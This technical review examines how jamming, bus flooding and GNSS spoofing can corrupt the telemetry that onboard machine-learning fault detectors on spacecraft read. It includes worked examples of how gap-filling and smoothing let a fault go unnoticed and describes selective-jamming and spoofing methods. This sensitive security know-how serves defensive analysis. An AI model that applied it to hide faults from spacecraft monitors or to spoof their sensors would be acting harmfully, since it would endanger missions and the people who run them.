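# Jamming, Spoofing and Replay Attacks on the Telemetry Used by Onboard Machine-Learning Models in Spacecraft

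## How telemetry reaches an onboard model and where it can be altered

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and status values that a spacecraft produces for use on board and by operators on the ground. The part that describes the spacecraft's own health, such as temperatures, voltages and on/off states, is called housekeeping data. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports about 80,000 housekeeping parameters for each of the GRACE Follow-On satellites, which map Earth's gravity.

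Engineers have traditionally checked these values against fixed limits. If a temperature leaves its range, the flight software raises an alarm and may put the spacecraft into safe mode, a reduced state that protects it after a suspected fault. Limits work well for foreseen failures but poorly for faults that stay within the range. *On-Board Anomaly Detection on a Flight-Ready System* (Koch, Krstova and colleagues) describes a case in which temperatures across a satellite's payload rose steeply and in an unusual combination, but no single reading crossed its limit. An electrical discharge then damaged the antenna.

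Cases like this explain the interest in anomaly detectors, models that learn normal telemetry and raise an alarm when new data depart from it. Some run on the ground, but running one on the spacecraft avoids the delay of sending telemetry to Earth, which *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) puts at seconds for low orbits and hours for deep space. In either location, the model depends on the telemetry it receives, so an attacker who can change the telemetry can change the model's output without modifying the model.

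### From sensor to alarm

A thermometer on a battery, for example, turns temperature into a voltage. A converter samples that voltage at intervals and rounds each sample to one of a fixed set of levels (quantisation). Electronics encode the result and send it to the onboard computer over a data bus, the wiring between the spacecraft's units. Flight software decodes the number and publishes it on the software bus, the message system through which flight programs exchange data and commands. Several programs may read it there, including the heater control, the limit checker, the program that packs telemetry for the ground and, where there is one, the anomaly detector.

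*An Interpretable Anomaly Detection and Identification Framework for Onboard ADCS Fault Management* (2026), a preprint on very small satellites, simulates much of this chain. Its simulator adds noise to each sensor signal, then samples, rounds, encodes and decodes it before the attitude controller (the program that keeps the spacecraft pointing the right way) uses it. The simulator introduces sensor faults just after the rounding, so every later step uses the faulty number, and the number's format doesn't show that it is wrong.

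The last part of the route, from flight software to model, differs between designs. In the Airbus and European Space Agency (ESA) design described by Koch and colleagues, the model runs on a separate co-processor. The main computer sends it telemetry in packets that follow PUS, a European standard for telemetry and commands. A supervisor program writes the values to a buffer and notifies the machine-learning application, which returns its prediction to the supervisor. The supervisor then reports any anomaly to the main computer. On OPS-SAT, a small experimental ESA satellite, an application written by the company KP Labs instead fetched its own data through the satellite's software framework, resampled them and split them into batches. ESA's *On-board anomaly detection from the OPS-SAT telemetry using deep learning* (2022) notes that fetching the data took longer than running the model. It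 also lists the number of missing readings among the model's inputs, so gaps in the telemetry also changed what the model received.

Models usually process several readings together. Koch and colleagues' models take windows of 60, 72 or 100 samples from 6 to 49 channels at once. If such a window slides forward one sample at a time, a single false reading stays in the model's input for at least 60 steps.

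The response to an alarm depends on how much authority the mission gives the model. Flight software can log the alarm, report it to operators, switch to a backup unit or enter safe mode. The further the software can go down that list without human approval, the more an attacker can gain from a false reading.

### From downlink to new model

The program that packs telemetry for the ground sends a copy of the same temperature reading over the telemetry, tracking and command (TT&C) link, the radio link between a spacecraft and its ground stations. The copy then goes from the ground station into an archive.

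The telemetry archive is often an incomplete, low-resolution copy of the data on board. ESA (2025) lists the poor resolution of operational data among the obstacles to training fault-detection algorithms on the ground. *Machine learning detects anomalies in OPS-SAT telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2023) reports many gaps in the archived signals and sampling intervals that ranged from an hour to a month. A model trained on such records may receive rather different data once it runs on the spacecraft.

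Ground detectors read the archive directly. The German Aerospace Center has run one, ATHMoS, since 2022 for the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. It covers more than 1,000 parameters in daily batches, and Helmsauer and colleagues retrain it on new data every day and every week. The archive affects onboard models indirectly, through training. An ESA presentation describes the usual practice, in which engineers train a model on the ground and either install it before launch or upload it later. The French space agency CNES trained its detector SESAM on the ground and uploaded it to OPS-SAT, as *Applying ML to Satellite Ground Segment Operations* recounts. IRT Saint Exupéry's *CIAR Project OPS Satellites IA* reports that a neural network was uploaded to OPS-SAT on 22 March 2021, though that network processed images.

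OrbitAI, another OPS-SAT experiment, is an exception to this loop. It trained its models on board, using live sensor data, to recognise when the camera lens needed protection from sunlight. A spacecraft that trains models this way has no archive for an attacker to corrupt, but false sensor readings go straight into the training data.

### Where an attacker can get in

Telemetry takes separate paths to the onboard model and the ground archive once flight software copies a value into a downlink packet. Corruption introduced before this step can reach both the model and the archive, but corruption introduced afterward affects only the ground copy.

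The earliest point at which an attacker can interfere with telemetry is outside the spacecraft, in the signal that a sensor receives. Many low-orbit satellites take their position and time from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo. An attacker can jam these faint radio signals by drowning them in interference, or spoof them by sending false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. Optical sensors are similarly exposed. One of the real faults that Koch and colleagues used came from a sensor that finds the boundary between the warm Earth and cold space. Unusually cold upper air blurred that boundary, noise in the pitch and roll measurements grew, the pointing estimate went wrong, and the satellite ended up in safe mode. The cause was natural, but an attacker would also act through the scene in front of the sensor. A thermometer inside a battery pack is not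 exposed in this way because it does not rely on a signal from outside the spacecraft.

To falsify a battery reading, an attacker would need access to the spacecraft's internal bus, for instance through compromised software or a component that was maliciously modified before delivery. This access is harder to get than a radio transmitter, but it gives far more control because the attacker may be able to alter any value sent over the bus. There is some evidence that such access is possible. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, by Shigol, Peled and colleagues, cites earlier work that demonstrated the compromise of a hosted payload, with OPS-SAT as the example.

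Jamming the downlink does not change what an onboard model reads, because the interference acts at the ground station's antenna. The thermometer, bus and detector on the spacecraft are unaffected. The jamming does deprive ground detectors and any later training of data. Shigol and colleagues write that jamming and spoofing "corrupt or block telemetry and sensor streams" and so make control and detection models fail. For an onboard model, that holds only when the spacecraft itself receives the affected signal and the model uses it, as with GNSS.

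The uplink carries commands and new models, and jamming it delays them. If the spacecraft accepted a forged command, that command could change an alarm threshold or replace a model. Either change would ruin the result without altering any measurements.

The ground archive is stored on ordinary computers and is vulnerable to the same intrusions as they are. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, by Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, collects more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents from 1962 to 2026 and finds that compromise of ground systems has become more common, as has GNSS interference. It treats attacks on machine-learning models themselves as a prospective threat, separate from the confirmed incidents. An altered archive affects a spacecraft only after operators train a model on it and upload that model.

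| Where the attack happens | Data that the onboard model reads | Data in the ground archive |
|---|---|---|
| Signal arriving at a sensor | False or missing | False or missing, once the telemetry comes down |
| Internal bus | False or missing, if the model uses the affected message | False or missing, if the ground packet draws on the same message |
| Downlink | Unchanged | Missing under jamming; false if the ground accepts a forged signal |
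| Uplink | Measurements unchanged, though a forged command could alter the model or its settings | No direct effect |
| Ground archive | Unchanged until a newly trained model goes up | False or missing |

### How a detector decides

One of the two main designs in the research is the forecasting detector, which uses recent telemetry to predict the next values. The Airbus/ESA model for the antenna failure is a detector of this kind. It is a small LSTM (long short-term memory network, which carries information from one time step to the next) with about 21,000 adjustable parameters.

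A reconstruction detector encodes a window of telemetry as an internal code, usually smaller than the window, and rebuilds the window from that code. Because the network is trained only on normal data, it rebuilds normal windows accurately and abnormal ones poorly. In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. Each window holds 16 readings from each of 16 channels, recorded on an ESA Earth-observation mission. Their code has 256 numbers, as many as the window, so the detector must rely on training rather than compression to rebuild abnormal windows poorly.

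Both designs produce an expected value to set against the measured one, and the usual alarm rule is the same for both. With $y_t$ for the measurement at time $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ for the predicted or reconstructed value, the size of the residual is

$$e_t = |y_t - \hat{y}_t|.$$

The detector smooths this, for example by averaging the last $m$ residuals, and compares the result with a threshold $\tau$:

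$$s_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} e_{t-i}, \qquad \text{alarm if } s_t > \tau.$$

Capelli and colleagues square the differences and average them over the window, then set the threshold so that fewer than one in a thousand normal windows raises an alarm. ATHMoS computes a different kind of score, but it too raises high-priority alarms only for deviations that persist across neighbouring windows.

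The designs differ in how a false measurement affects the expected value. A forecast of $\hat{y}_t$ uses only earlier readings, so a sudden false value at time $t$ at first shows up in full in the difference between the measured and expected values, then starts to contaminate later forecasts. In a reconstruction, $y_t is part of the input, so a false value can pull its own reconstruction towards it, by an amount that depends on the network and the shape of the error. In the reaction-wheel tests, the researchers added five kinds of synthetic fault, either to all four wheels or to one. They scored the detector by the probability that a faulty window gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. This probability was 0.97 for a constant offset on a single wheel and 1 for each of the other nine cases. These results are excellent, but the faults carried as much energy as the signal itself, and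 an attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose a much smaller error.

### A battery channel as an example

To illustrate the trade-offs in the alarm rule, suppose a detector predicts a battery's temperature once a minute. In normal operation, the difference between measurement and prediction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The alarm threshold is 0.6 °C, or three standard deviations. These numbers are invented, but the setting is fairly realistic. In *Anomaly Detection Using Deep Learning Respecting the Resources on Board a CubeSat*, Horne, Mauw and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on temperatures from a laboratory satellite with a malfunctioning component.

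Without smoothing, about 0.27% of healthy readings exceed the threshold if the residuals are normally distributed. At one reading a minute, that is about four false alarms a day, probably too many for an operations team to tolerate for long. Averaging the absolute values of the last five residuals nearly eliminates these alarms, because the average is normally about 0.16 °C and, if the residuals are independent, has a standard deviation of only about 0.05 °C.

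Smoothing, like any step that makes a detector less prone to false alarms, also makes false data harder to detect. A single false reading must now be wrong by about 2.4 °C to trigger the alarm on its own, up from 0.6 °C. If the measurement suddenly jumps by 1 °C and stays there, the alarm typically comes on the third reading instead of the first. In practice, the errors of a thermal model tend to drift together as the satellite passes in and out of Earth's shadow, which would change the number of false alarms but not the basic tradeoff.

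### Models that steer

A learned controller is a trained model that turns measurements into control actions, such as torques for turning the spacecraft. It gets its data by the same onboard route as a detector. Unlike a detector, it can act on a false measurement without any threshold being crossed, and its actions change the measurements it receives next. Shigol and colleagues list learned controllers for attitude stabilisation and manoeuvre planning, some built on LSTMs and some on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. An ESA plan describes an in-orbit test bed whose AI-enabled controller would have access to all available telemetry and would drive the satellite's actuators. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind autonomy software has run on a satellite in low orbit, though autonomy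 software does not necessarily contain a learned controller.

### What has flown

Koch and colleagues ran the "flight-ready" Airbus/ESA detector on a commercial evaluation board on the ground and report no flight. For the Earth-sensor fault, the original model was 82.5% accurate on recorded telemetry. Accuracy fell to 58.9% after the team converted the model's numbers to small integers to save power and time, then rose to 66.1% after they retrained it to account for the conversion. At that level, the detector missed about a third of the abnormal windows and raised an alarm on about a third of the normal ones. The antenna model fell from 92.3% to 81% on its accelerator, perhaps because of memory interference from another part of the chip. Only the solar-array model kept its accuracy, at 99.9%, and its data came from a simulated micrometeoroid strike. Error rates as high as the Earth-sensor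 model's, even without an attack, would help a patient attacker go unnoticed.

The best-documented detectors to reach orbit flew on OPS-SAT, and they follow neither of the two dominant designs. KP Labs used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and gave it simple features of each stretch of signal, such as its variance and number of peaks. According to Ruszczak and colleagues, KP Labs chose this approach because the satellite's signals were so noisy and irregular that forecasting the normal signal and comparing it with the readings could easily become infeasible. The alarm rule above therefore fits most laboratory work better than the OPS-SAT detectors.

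ESA reports that the KP Labs detector was 95.7% accurate on labelled recordings, but gives no score for its performance in orbit. The 2023 paper reports 98.4% accuracy for a version that raised no false alarms on the test set but caught only 73% of the anomalies. Those two figures cannot both be simple counts over the 533 test fragments, because 117 fragments were anomalous and missing 27% of them would limit accuracy to about 94%. The paper may have averaged its scores over channels. Either way, the recall of 73% is more useful here than the accuracy, because it shows how many anomalies the detector missed.

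SESAM, the CNES detector, ran on OPS-SAT for a limited number of parameters. It used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, and a clustering method. Helmsauer and colleagues say that its goal of quick onboard detection proved difficult to achieve. OPS-SAT re-entered the atmosphere on 22 May 2024 (*The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, 2024).

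Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly focused on fitting better models onto small processors. McCormick, Adetomi and O'Neill (2025), in *Deploying AI-based Spacecraft Telemetry Anomaly Detection on an Adaptive System-on-Chip Solution*, present simulation and hardware results for an LSTM detector. The detector in the preprint on very small satellites ran on a microcontroller with simulated data. Misa Moreira, Shneider and Hein (2025), in *Edge Computing in Space*, designed a payload that looks for hot spots with thermal cameras and trained its model on laboratory images. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares detectors on ESA's public benchmark of recorded telemetry from three missions, which the study of edge devices also uses. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026), a survey, describes similar tests on simulated satellites, an engineering model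 in a laboratory and recordings from OPS-SAT.

*AI for Autonomous Operation of Small Satellite Missions* (2026) describes an onboard detector that the space companies Craft Prospect and GMV are developing, alongside a learned planner that a separate supervisor program would check. The German Aerospace Center planned a first onboard version of ATHMoS for CAPTn-1, a CubeSat due for launch in 2026, with a research phase in 2027 to test how well it works. Shigol and colleagues judge that machine learning on telemetry advises operators but does not yet diagnose faults autonomously. An attacker who fooled such a model would still have to deceive the operator reading its advice.

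## Jamming and flooding: missing, late and noisy data

An attacker can disturb a model without forging any measurements, by blocking or delaying real ones. Jamming interferes with the radio signals that carry the data, while denial of service overloads a link, bus or processor so that legitimate data arrive late or not at all. Either attack may leave gaps in the model's input, and the effect on the model then depends largely on how the flight software fills them.

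### Interference against signal

Whether jamming succeeds depends on how strong the interference is at the receiver compared with the wanted signal. In its simplest form, the ratio is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2\frac{G_J}{G_S}.$$

Here $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the powers that the jammer and the genuine transmitter send towards the receiver, $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from it, and $G_J$ and $G_S$ describe how well the receiving antenna picks up signals from each direction. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 30 dB is a factor of 1,000.

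A jammer on the ground can be much closer to a GNSS receiver in low orbit than the navigation satellites are. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so a satellite at 500 km is roughly 40 times closer to a transmitter directly below it than to a GPS satellite directly above. Received power falls with the square of the distance, which gives the jammer an advantage of about 1,500 times, or 32 dB, from distance alone. GNSS antennas on satellites usually face away from Earth, which reduces this advantage. The Ukrainian news report *Неочікувана жертва* ("Unexpected victim"), published by 24tv.ua, says Kian Bostani Nezhad, who led work on a map of satellite interference at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), told reporters that satellites are surprisingly easy to jam because no hills, buildings or plants stand between them and the ground.

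The command uplink is harder to jam. The ground station and the jammer are both on Earth, at similar distances from the spacecraft, so the outcome depends mostly on transmitted power, where a station with a large dish has a clear advantage. On the downlink, a jammer may be much closer to the receiving ground station than the satellite is, but the station's dish points at the satellite and picks up little from other directions, and terrain can block the interference completely.

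Of the uplink, the downlink and the GNSS receiver, only the receiver normally supplies an onboard model with measurements, so jamming either link leaves the model's inputs unchanged.

### GPS reception measured in orbit

In June 2025, the Californian company Xona Space Systems launched Pulsar-0, an experimental satellite, to test its own navigation signals. The satellite orbits at about 500 km and also carries a GPS receiver. Pultarova (2026), in *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'*, reports for Space.com that GPS signal strength at the satellite fell from the usual 40 decibels to as little as 10 in the worst areas. Reception was good over North America but was degraded to some extent from France to the borders of Pakistan.

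"Signal strength" is a loose description of this figure. Centrum.cz's *GPS nefungovala od Francie až po Pákistán, satelit poprvé změřil rozsah rušení*, a Czech news report, gives the unit as dB-Hz, which belongs to a ratio: the power of the GPS signal divided by the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth. With $C$ for the signal, $N_0$ for the natural noise and $I_0$ for the interference, the receiver measures something close to

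$$\frac{C}{N_0 + I_0}.$$

The GPS satellites transmit as before, so $C$ stays the same. If the ratio falls by 30 dB, the denominator has grown by a factor of 1,000, so nearly all the noise in the receiver now comes from the interference. Many ordinary receivers lose the signal well before the ratio falls to 10 dB-Hz.

The 10-decibel figure is the worst value, not an average, and it reached the public through press reports. Xona's own account, *Seeing Is Believing* by co-founder Adrien Perkins, mentions 22 terabytes of GNSS observations from orbit but doesn't give the figure. Xona has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a stronger navigation signal as a remedy for jamming.

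Other satellites, however, have recorded much the same thing. In data from its small satellites, the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded US research centre, found what its researcher John Janeski called "a giant hole" in GPS reception above Ukraine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS Jamming Extends to Low-Earth Orbit as Pentagon Races to Bolster Constellation* reports that the jamming reaches up to 1,200 miles (1,900 km) above the Earth. *Jamming that even satellites can hear ('deaf zones' over Europe & Asia)* (2026), a post by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, summarises the DTU researchers' study of five years of data from European and commercial satellites. They concluded that interference from the area of the Russia–Ukraine war can block reception over a region thousands of kilometres across, and that the problem has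 worsened since 2024.

Other spacecraft observed such interference from orbit before Pulsar-0 did, though Pultarova describes Pulsar-0's map as a first. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) uses background noise recorded by CYGNSS, a group of NASA satellites that study reflected GPS signals, to monitor interference, and cites earlier detections from the International Space Station.

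A spacecraft can lose GPS without being attacked. A receiver needs signals from at least four navigation satellites to solve for its three position coordinates and its own clock error. *Investigating the Role of Geomagnetic Activity in Loss of Navigational Capability* (Knudsen and Ghadjari, 2025) studies periods when ESA's Swarm satellites tracked fewer than four. One natural cause is bubbles of thin plasma that rise through the upper atmosphere after sunset and disrupt the signals, mostly above the magnetic equator (ESA, *Swarm decodes mathematical pattern behind GPS outages*). Place and time of day therefore help to distinguish natural outages from jamming. 24tv.ua reports that DTU's map shows where satellites encounter interference, but cannot identify the transmitter or show whether the interference was deliberate.

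None of these measurements involved a learned model, but they show that GPS, one of the inputs a model might use, regularly drops out over certain parts of the world. They also allow a rough estimate of how long the gaps last. A satellite in low orbit passes over the ground at about 7 km/s, so it would lose GPS for about seven minutes each time it crossed a blocked region 3,000 km wide.

### Jamming the telemetry link selectively

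Blocking a whole radio link is easy to notice. An attacker could use fewer resources by interfering only with the parts of the transmission that matter. Gecgel and Karabulut Kurt (2021) simulated this kind of attack in *Intermittent Jamming against Telemetry and Telecommand of Satellite Systems* and tested whether a classifier could recognise it.

They modelled telemetry and commands as a signal spread over many narrow frequency channels, and simulated three kinds of attack. Barrage jamming covers the whole band with noise. Pilot jamming disrupts only the known reference tones that a receiver uses to correct for distortion during transmission. Intermittent jamming, their new proposal, switches on only at the times and frequencies where the attacker expects particular content, such as the satellite's position or the state of a subsystem. In every case, the jamming was 1 to 100 times as powerful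 as the signal.

The detector was a small convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of model common in image recognition. It used a picture of how the signal's power varied over time and frequency to classify whether jamming was present. For comparison, the researchers trained a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary. They repeated the tests with the genuine signal at three different levels above the natural noise.

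| Attacks in the test | Signal above noise | CNN accuracy | SVM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent only | 5 dB | 80.4% | 83.4% |
| Intermittent only | 10 dB | 88.8% | 84.7% |
| Intermittent only | 15 dB | 93.1% | 86.1% |
| All three kinds | 5 dB | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| All three kinds | 10 dB | 99.5% | 91.3% |
| All three kinds | 15 dB | 99.7% | 91.8% |

Intermittent jamming was the hardest to detect, unsurprisingly, since it leaves most of the signal untouched. The simpler SVM did slightly better than the CNN on the noisiest signals. When the researchers pooled the three noise levels for the intermittent attack, the CNN reached 96% and the SVM 84.9%. The CNN did better on the pooled data than at any single noise level, perhaps because the pooled training set was larger.

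Even these accuracies would mean many errors in a single pass over a ground station. Each sample covers a tenth of a second, so a ten-minute pass would produce 6,000 decisions. About 18 of them would be wrong at 99.7% accuracy, and more than 400 at 93.1%. Operators would have to combine many decisions before acting on any of them.

The bigger weakness is that the study used a conceptual signal, of a type that spacecraft TT&C links do not usually use, and assumed that the attacker knew which content sat where in each frame. Encryption or a changing frame layout would make that knowledge much harder to get. The study also measured only whether jamming could be recognised, and did not test how the damaged telemetry would affect a fault detector. If the attack did work on a real downlink, the archive would have gaps in a few chosen channels while the rest looked healthy, and an operator could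 easily attribute the gaps to a poor connection.

Researchers can study GNSS jamming using real interference. *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026) reports experiments in low orbit on locating ground jammers and removing their interference from the received signal. It notes that receivers flying over jammers produce measurably worse position and time solutions, so the receiver's quality figures can serve as a warning.

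### Flooding a bus or a processor

An overload on board can delay or block a battery thermometer's readings, even though radio interference doesn't reach them. Flight programs typically receive software-bus messages through queues of limited length. If a compromised program publishes messages faster than the detector can read them, the detector's queue fills up and later messages are lost. The detector falls behind even before the queue is full. If ten battery readings taken one minute apart are waiting, the detector is working from data that is ten minutes old.

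An overloaded processor has a similar effect. Flight software runs the most urgent work, such as attitude control, first, and a fault detector is likely to have low priority. The satellite could then keep pointing correctly while its detector ran late or skipped readings. A separate co-processor, as in the Airbus/ESA design, protects the model's computing time but still depends on the main computer to send it telemetry.

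An attacker on a wired bus may be able to do harm without flooding it. *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (2017) analyses MIL-STD-1553, a standard that military aircraft and many spacecraft use. It describes how a compromised unit could cause collisions that corrupt data, so that other systems keep using outdated values. In one scenario, the attacker waits until the aircraft enters a certain area and then stops location updates from reaching the navigation system. Losing a few messages at the right moment can do more harm than constant disruption, and it attracts less attention.

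Laboratory experiments have mostly achieved denial of service by crashing the target. *Towards a Unified Cybersecurity Testing Lab* (2023) reports fuzzing tests on ESAT, a small satellite built by Theia Space. Fuzzing means sending many unusual or malformed inputs to see what breaks. The researchers found particular packets and sequences that reliably cut off communication with the device until someone performed a hard reset. A hard reset is easy in a laboratory but may be impossible in orbit unless the satellite has an independent circuit to restart itself.

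In a second experiment, described in *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025), a rogue ground station sends a malicious command to a satellite testbed. The communications module places the command on the software bus, and the program that handles commands and data executes it, which crashes the flight software. The work presents this as a re-creation of the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 satellite, which disrupted 90% of pagers in the United States. Engineers generally attribute that failure to faulty electronics, so the experiment is better evidence of what a malicious command could do than of what happened to Galaxy 4.

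*SCRM* (2026), which appears to describe the same test, also reports that after the researchers protected the radio link cryptographically, the testbed rejected the injected command. The command failed message authentication, a check that a message comes from an approved sender. This kind of authentication stops an outsider's command, but it would do nothing against radio noise and little against a program already on board that has permission to publish on the bus.

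A flight software crash stops the telemetry altogether, and probably the detector too if it runs on the same computer, so operators will notice. A moderate flood leaves everything running, but on late or incomplete data.

### What reaches the model

Most models require a number in every position of their input, so the software has to fill in any missing reading. It can repeat the last value, insert an average, interpolate linearly between the readings on either side of the gap, or use a prediction. The model usually cannot distinguish the substitute from a measurement.

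The best substitute for a missing value depends on the quantity. Repeating the last known position would be badly wrong, because a low-orbit satellite travels about 3,000 km during a seven-minute outage. Calculating the position from the known orbit works far better. RNTF's *Conflict GPS jamming impacting LEO satellites* (2024) states that most satellites can carry valid time and location through a jammed area, though operations degrade more as interference increases. Time is easier to estimate than position, because an inexpensive onboard clock that gains or loses one part in a million would drift by less than half a millisecond in seven minutes, too little to affect a temperature reading taken once a minute.

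Jamming can still affect a battery detector indirectly. Suppose the detector uses the satellite's position to predict when the battery will cool in Earth's shadow. If jamming freezes the position data, the detector predicts sunlight after the satellite has entered the shadow, and a healthy temperature looks abnormal. Losing GPS may also change how the spacecraft behaves. Xona's co-founder Kaz Gunning told Pultarova that a satellite without GPS cannot position itself properly to take images or point its antenna accurately at a ground station. If the satellite cancels an imaging session as a result, its power use and temperatures change, and the detector receives real readings in an unusual pattern.

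### Filling a gap in the battery readings

The battery channel described earlier had one reading a minute. Its normal residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the alarm was triggered when the average absolute value of the last five residuals exceeded 0.6 °C. Suppose a flooded bus loses ten readings in a row. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the detector knows the normal temperature at each point of the orbit, so the values substituted for the lost readings affect only the measured side of the comparison.

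If the software repeats the last value, a false alarm can arise when the temperature ought to be changing. Say the battery normally cools by 0.25 °C a minute in shadow. The repeated value is 0.25 °C too warm after one minute, 0.5 °C after two, and so on. At the fifth missing reading, the average residual is

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 1.00 + 1.25}{5} = 0.75\ ^\circ\text{C},$$

and the alarm goes off for a healthy battery.

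The same rule hides a fault when the temperature should be steady. If a faulty battery starts to warm by 0.25 °C a minute as the gap begins, a detector with real readings would typically raise the alarm after five minutes. If the detector gets the last value repeated instead, the battery appears steady for the whole gap, and the alarm comes in the eleventh or twelfth minute, when the battery is almost 3 °C too warm.

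Drawing a straight line across the gap works well for steady cooling but fails when the temperature changes direction. If the satellite leaves the shadow halfway through the gap, the battery cools for five minutes and then warms again, and the line misses the dip. If the battery cools and warms at the same rate, the average residual reaches about 1 °C, enough for a false alarm. A fault that begins and ends inside the gap, such as a heater that sticks on for a few minutes, is lost completely. The method also suits a ground archive better than an onboard detector, which would have to wait for the first reading after the gap.

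Filling gaps with the long-term average is cruder. If the battery is normally 4 °C below its average at that point in the orbit, the first substituted value is enough to set off the alarm. If its normal temperature there is close to the average, an overheating battery looks healthy until the readings return.

The detector's own prediction is the most deceptive substitute for a missing reading, although it looks the most sensible. It makes the residual zero, so the detector cannot raise an alarm during the gap, even if the battery is faulty. The zeros also stay in the average afterwards, so the first real reading must differ from the prediction by more than 3 °C to trigger the alarm on its own, compared with about 2.4 °C in normal operation. An attacker who caused a short gap just before a fault would therefore make the detector slightly less sensitive to that fault.

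Real models complicate these results because the substitutes also become part of their input. A forecasting detector that receives ten identical readings may predict an eleventh, which removes the false alarm in shadow but still leaves the fault hidden. A reconstruction detector may reproduce a flat line accurately and give it a low anomaly score, even though a real sensor's readings would never be so steady. In a window of 60 readings, at least one of the ten substitutes remains for 69 minutes, long after the flood has ended.

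Alternatively, the software can leave the gap visible. It can skip missing readings and average the last five real residuals, with a separate alarm for missing data. It can also give the model the number of missing readings, as the KP Labs detector on OPS-SAT did, so that the model can learn to distinguish a steady temperature from a dead channel. But an attacker who can cause gaps then controls that input.

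### More noise

Jamming too weak to block a GNSS receiver can still make its output less accurate. As the interference grows, the receiver measures the distance to each navigation satellite less precisely, and it may lose some satellites while keeping enough to calculate a position. The model then gets a complete series of readings, but the readings scatter more.

The battery's alarm rule illustrates the effect, although in practice the effect would occur in a channel that depends on GNSS. If the standard deviation of the residuals triples from 0.2 to 0.6, the average size of five residuals rises from about 0.16 to 0.48. That average then exceeds the threshold of 0.6 on roughly one reading in five with no fault present. Operators might well respond to so many false alarms by tripling the threshold to 1.8. A steady error of 1, which the original rule caught on the third reading, would then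 almost never raise an alarm.

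## Spoofing: false sensor signals and forged packets

Spoofing gives a model false values without the gaps or extra noise that can reveal jamming.

False values can enter from outside the spacecraft or from inside it. An outside attacker transmits a counterfeit signal, which a working sensor then reports accurately. An attacker with access to onboard systems can bypass the sensor and send forged messages under its name. A GNSS receiver is vulnerable to both attacks, but a battery thermometer only to forged messages. The defences have little in common, because checking radio signals does not stop a malicious program on board, and checking onboard programs does not stop a counterfeit signal.

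### How false signals move a position and a clock

A GNSS receiver measures how long each navigation signal took to arrive and converts the delay to a distance. Its own clock is imperfect, so every distance contains the same unknown error. For navigation satellite $n$, at the known position $\mathbf{s}_n$, the measured distance is

$$\rho_n = \lVert \mathbf{s}_n - \mathbf{r} \rVert + c\,b,$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the receiver's position, $b$ is the error of its clock and $c$ is the speed of light. Four such distances are enough to solve for $\mathbf{r}$ and $b$.

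These equations do not depend on who sent the signals. If every counterfeit signal arrives one microsecond later than the real one, all the measured distances grow by 300 m, which shifts the calculated time by a microsecond but leaves the calculated position unchanged. If the delays differ between satellites in the right pattern, the position shifts too. The receiver also calculates its velocity from the Doppler shift (the change in a signal's frequency caused by motion), so a convincing forgery needs the right frequencies too.

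*Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis et al., 2025) distinguishes targeted from broadcast spoofing. In targeted spoofing, the attacker tracks one receiver in real time and gradually shifts its computed position or time away from the true value. This form is expensive, hard to detect and the least common. In broadcast spoofing, the attacker sends the same false signals across a wide area, and a victim's position or clock usually jumps. Clements and colleagues call such a jump trivial to detect with basic checks, but many receivers now in service lack them.

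Spoofers meant for aircraft and ships often broadcast signals that imitate a fixed place on the ground. A satellite that should be 500 km up and moving at 7.6 km/s can easily reject a fix that puts it at rest at ground level, provided its software checks the fix against the expected orbit.

The satellite's motion also leaves a mark on the counterfeit signals. They all come from one transmitter, so they all share the Doppler shift between that transmitter and the satellite. A shift common to every signal looks just like an error in the rate of the receiver's clock, and the receiver's calculation puts it there:

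$$\text{apparent clock drift} = \frac{v}{c} + \text{ordinary clock errors}.$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which the distance between satellite and transmitter changes. During a single pass, a low-orbit satellite can go from approaching the transmitter at about 7 km/s to receding at the same speed, so the receiver's clock would seem to go from gaining over 20 microseconds a second to losing as much, which real receiver clocks don't do. An attacker targeting a specific satellite could compensate for the motion, but would need to predict the satellite's orbit accurately.

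Clements and colleagues used a ground station in Perth, Australia, to transmit a recording of real GPS signals to a satellite run by Spire Global. The signals had been recorded on a roof in Austin, Texas. The transmission used a frequency band well away from GNSS to avoid disturbing other users. The satellite recorded 20 seconds of it while passing over, and the team later processed the satellite's recording on the ground with a software receiver. The receiver calculated a position within 46 m of the Austin roof and a clock drift of 4,810 m/s, or about 16 microseconds per second.

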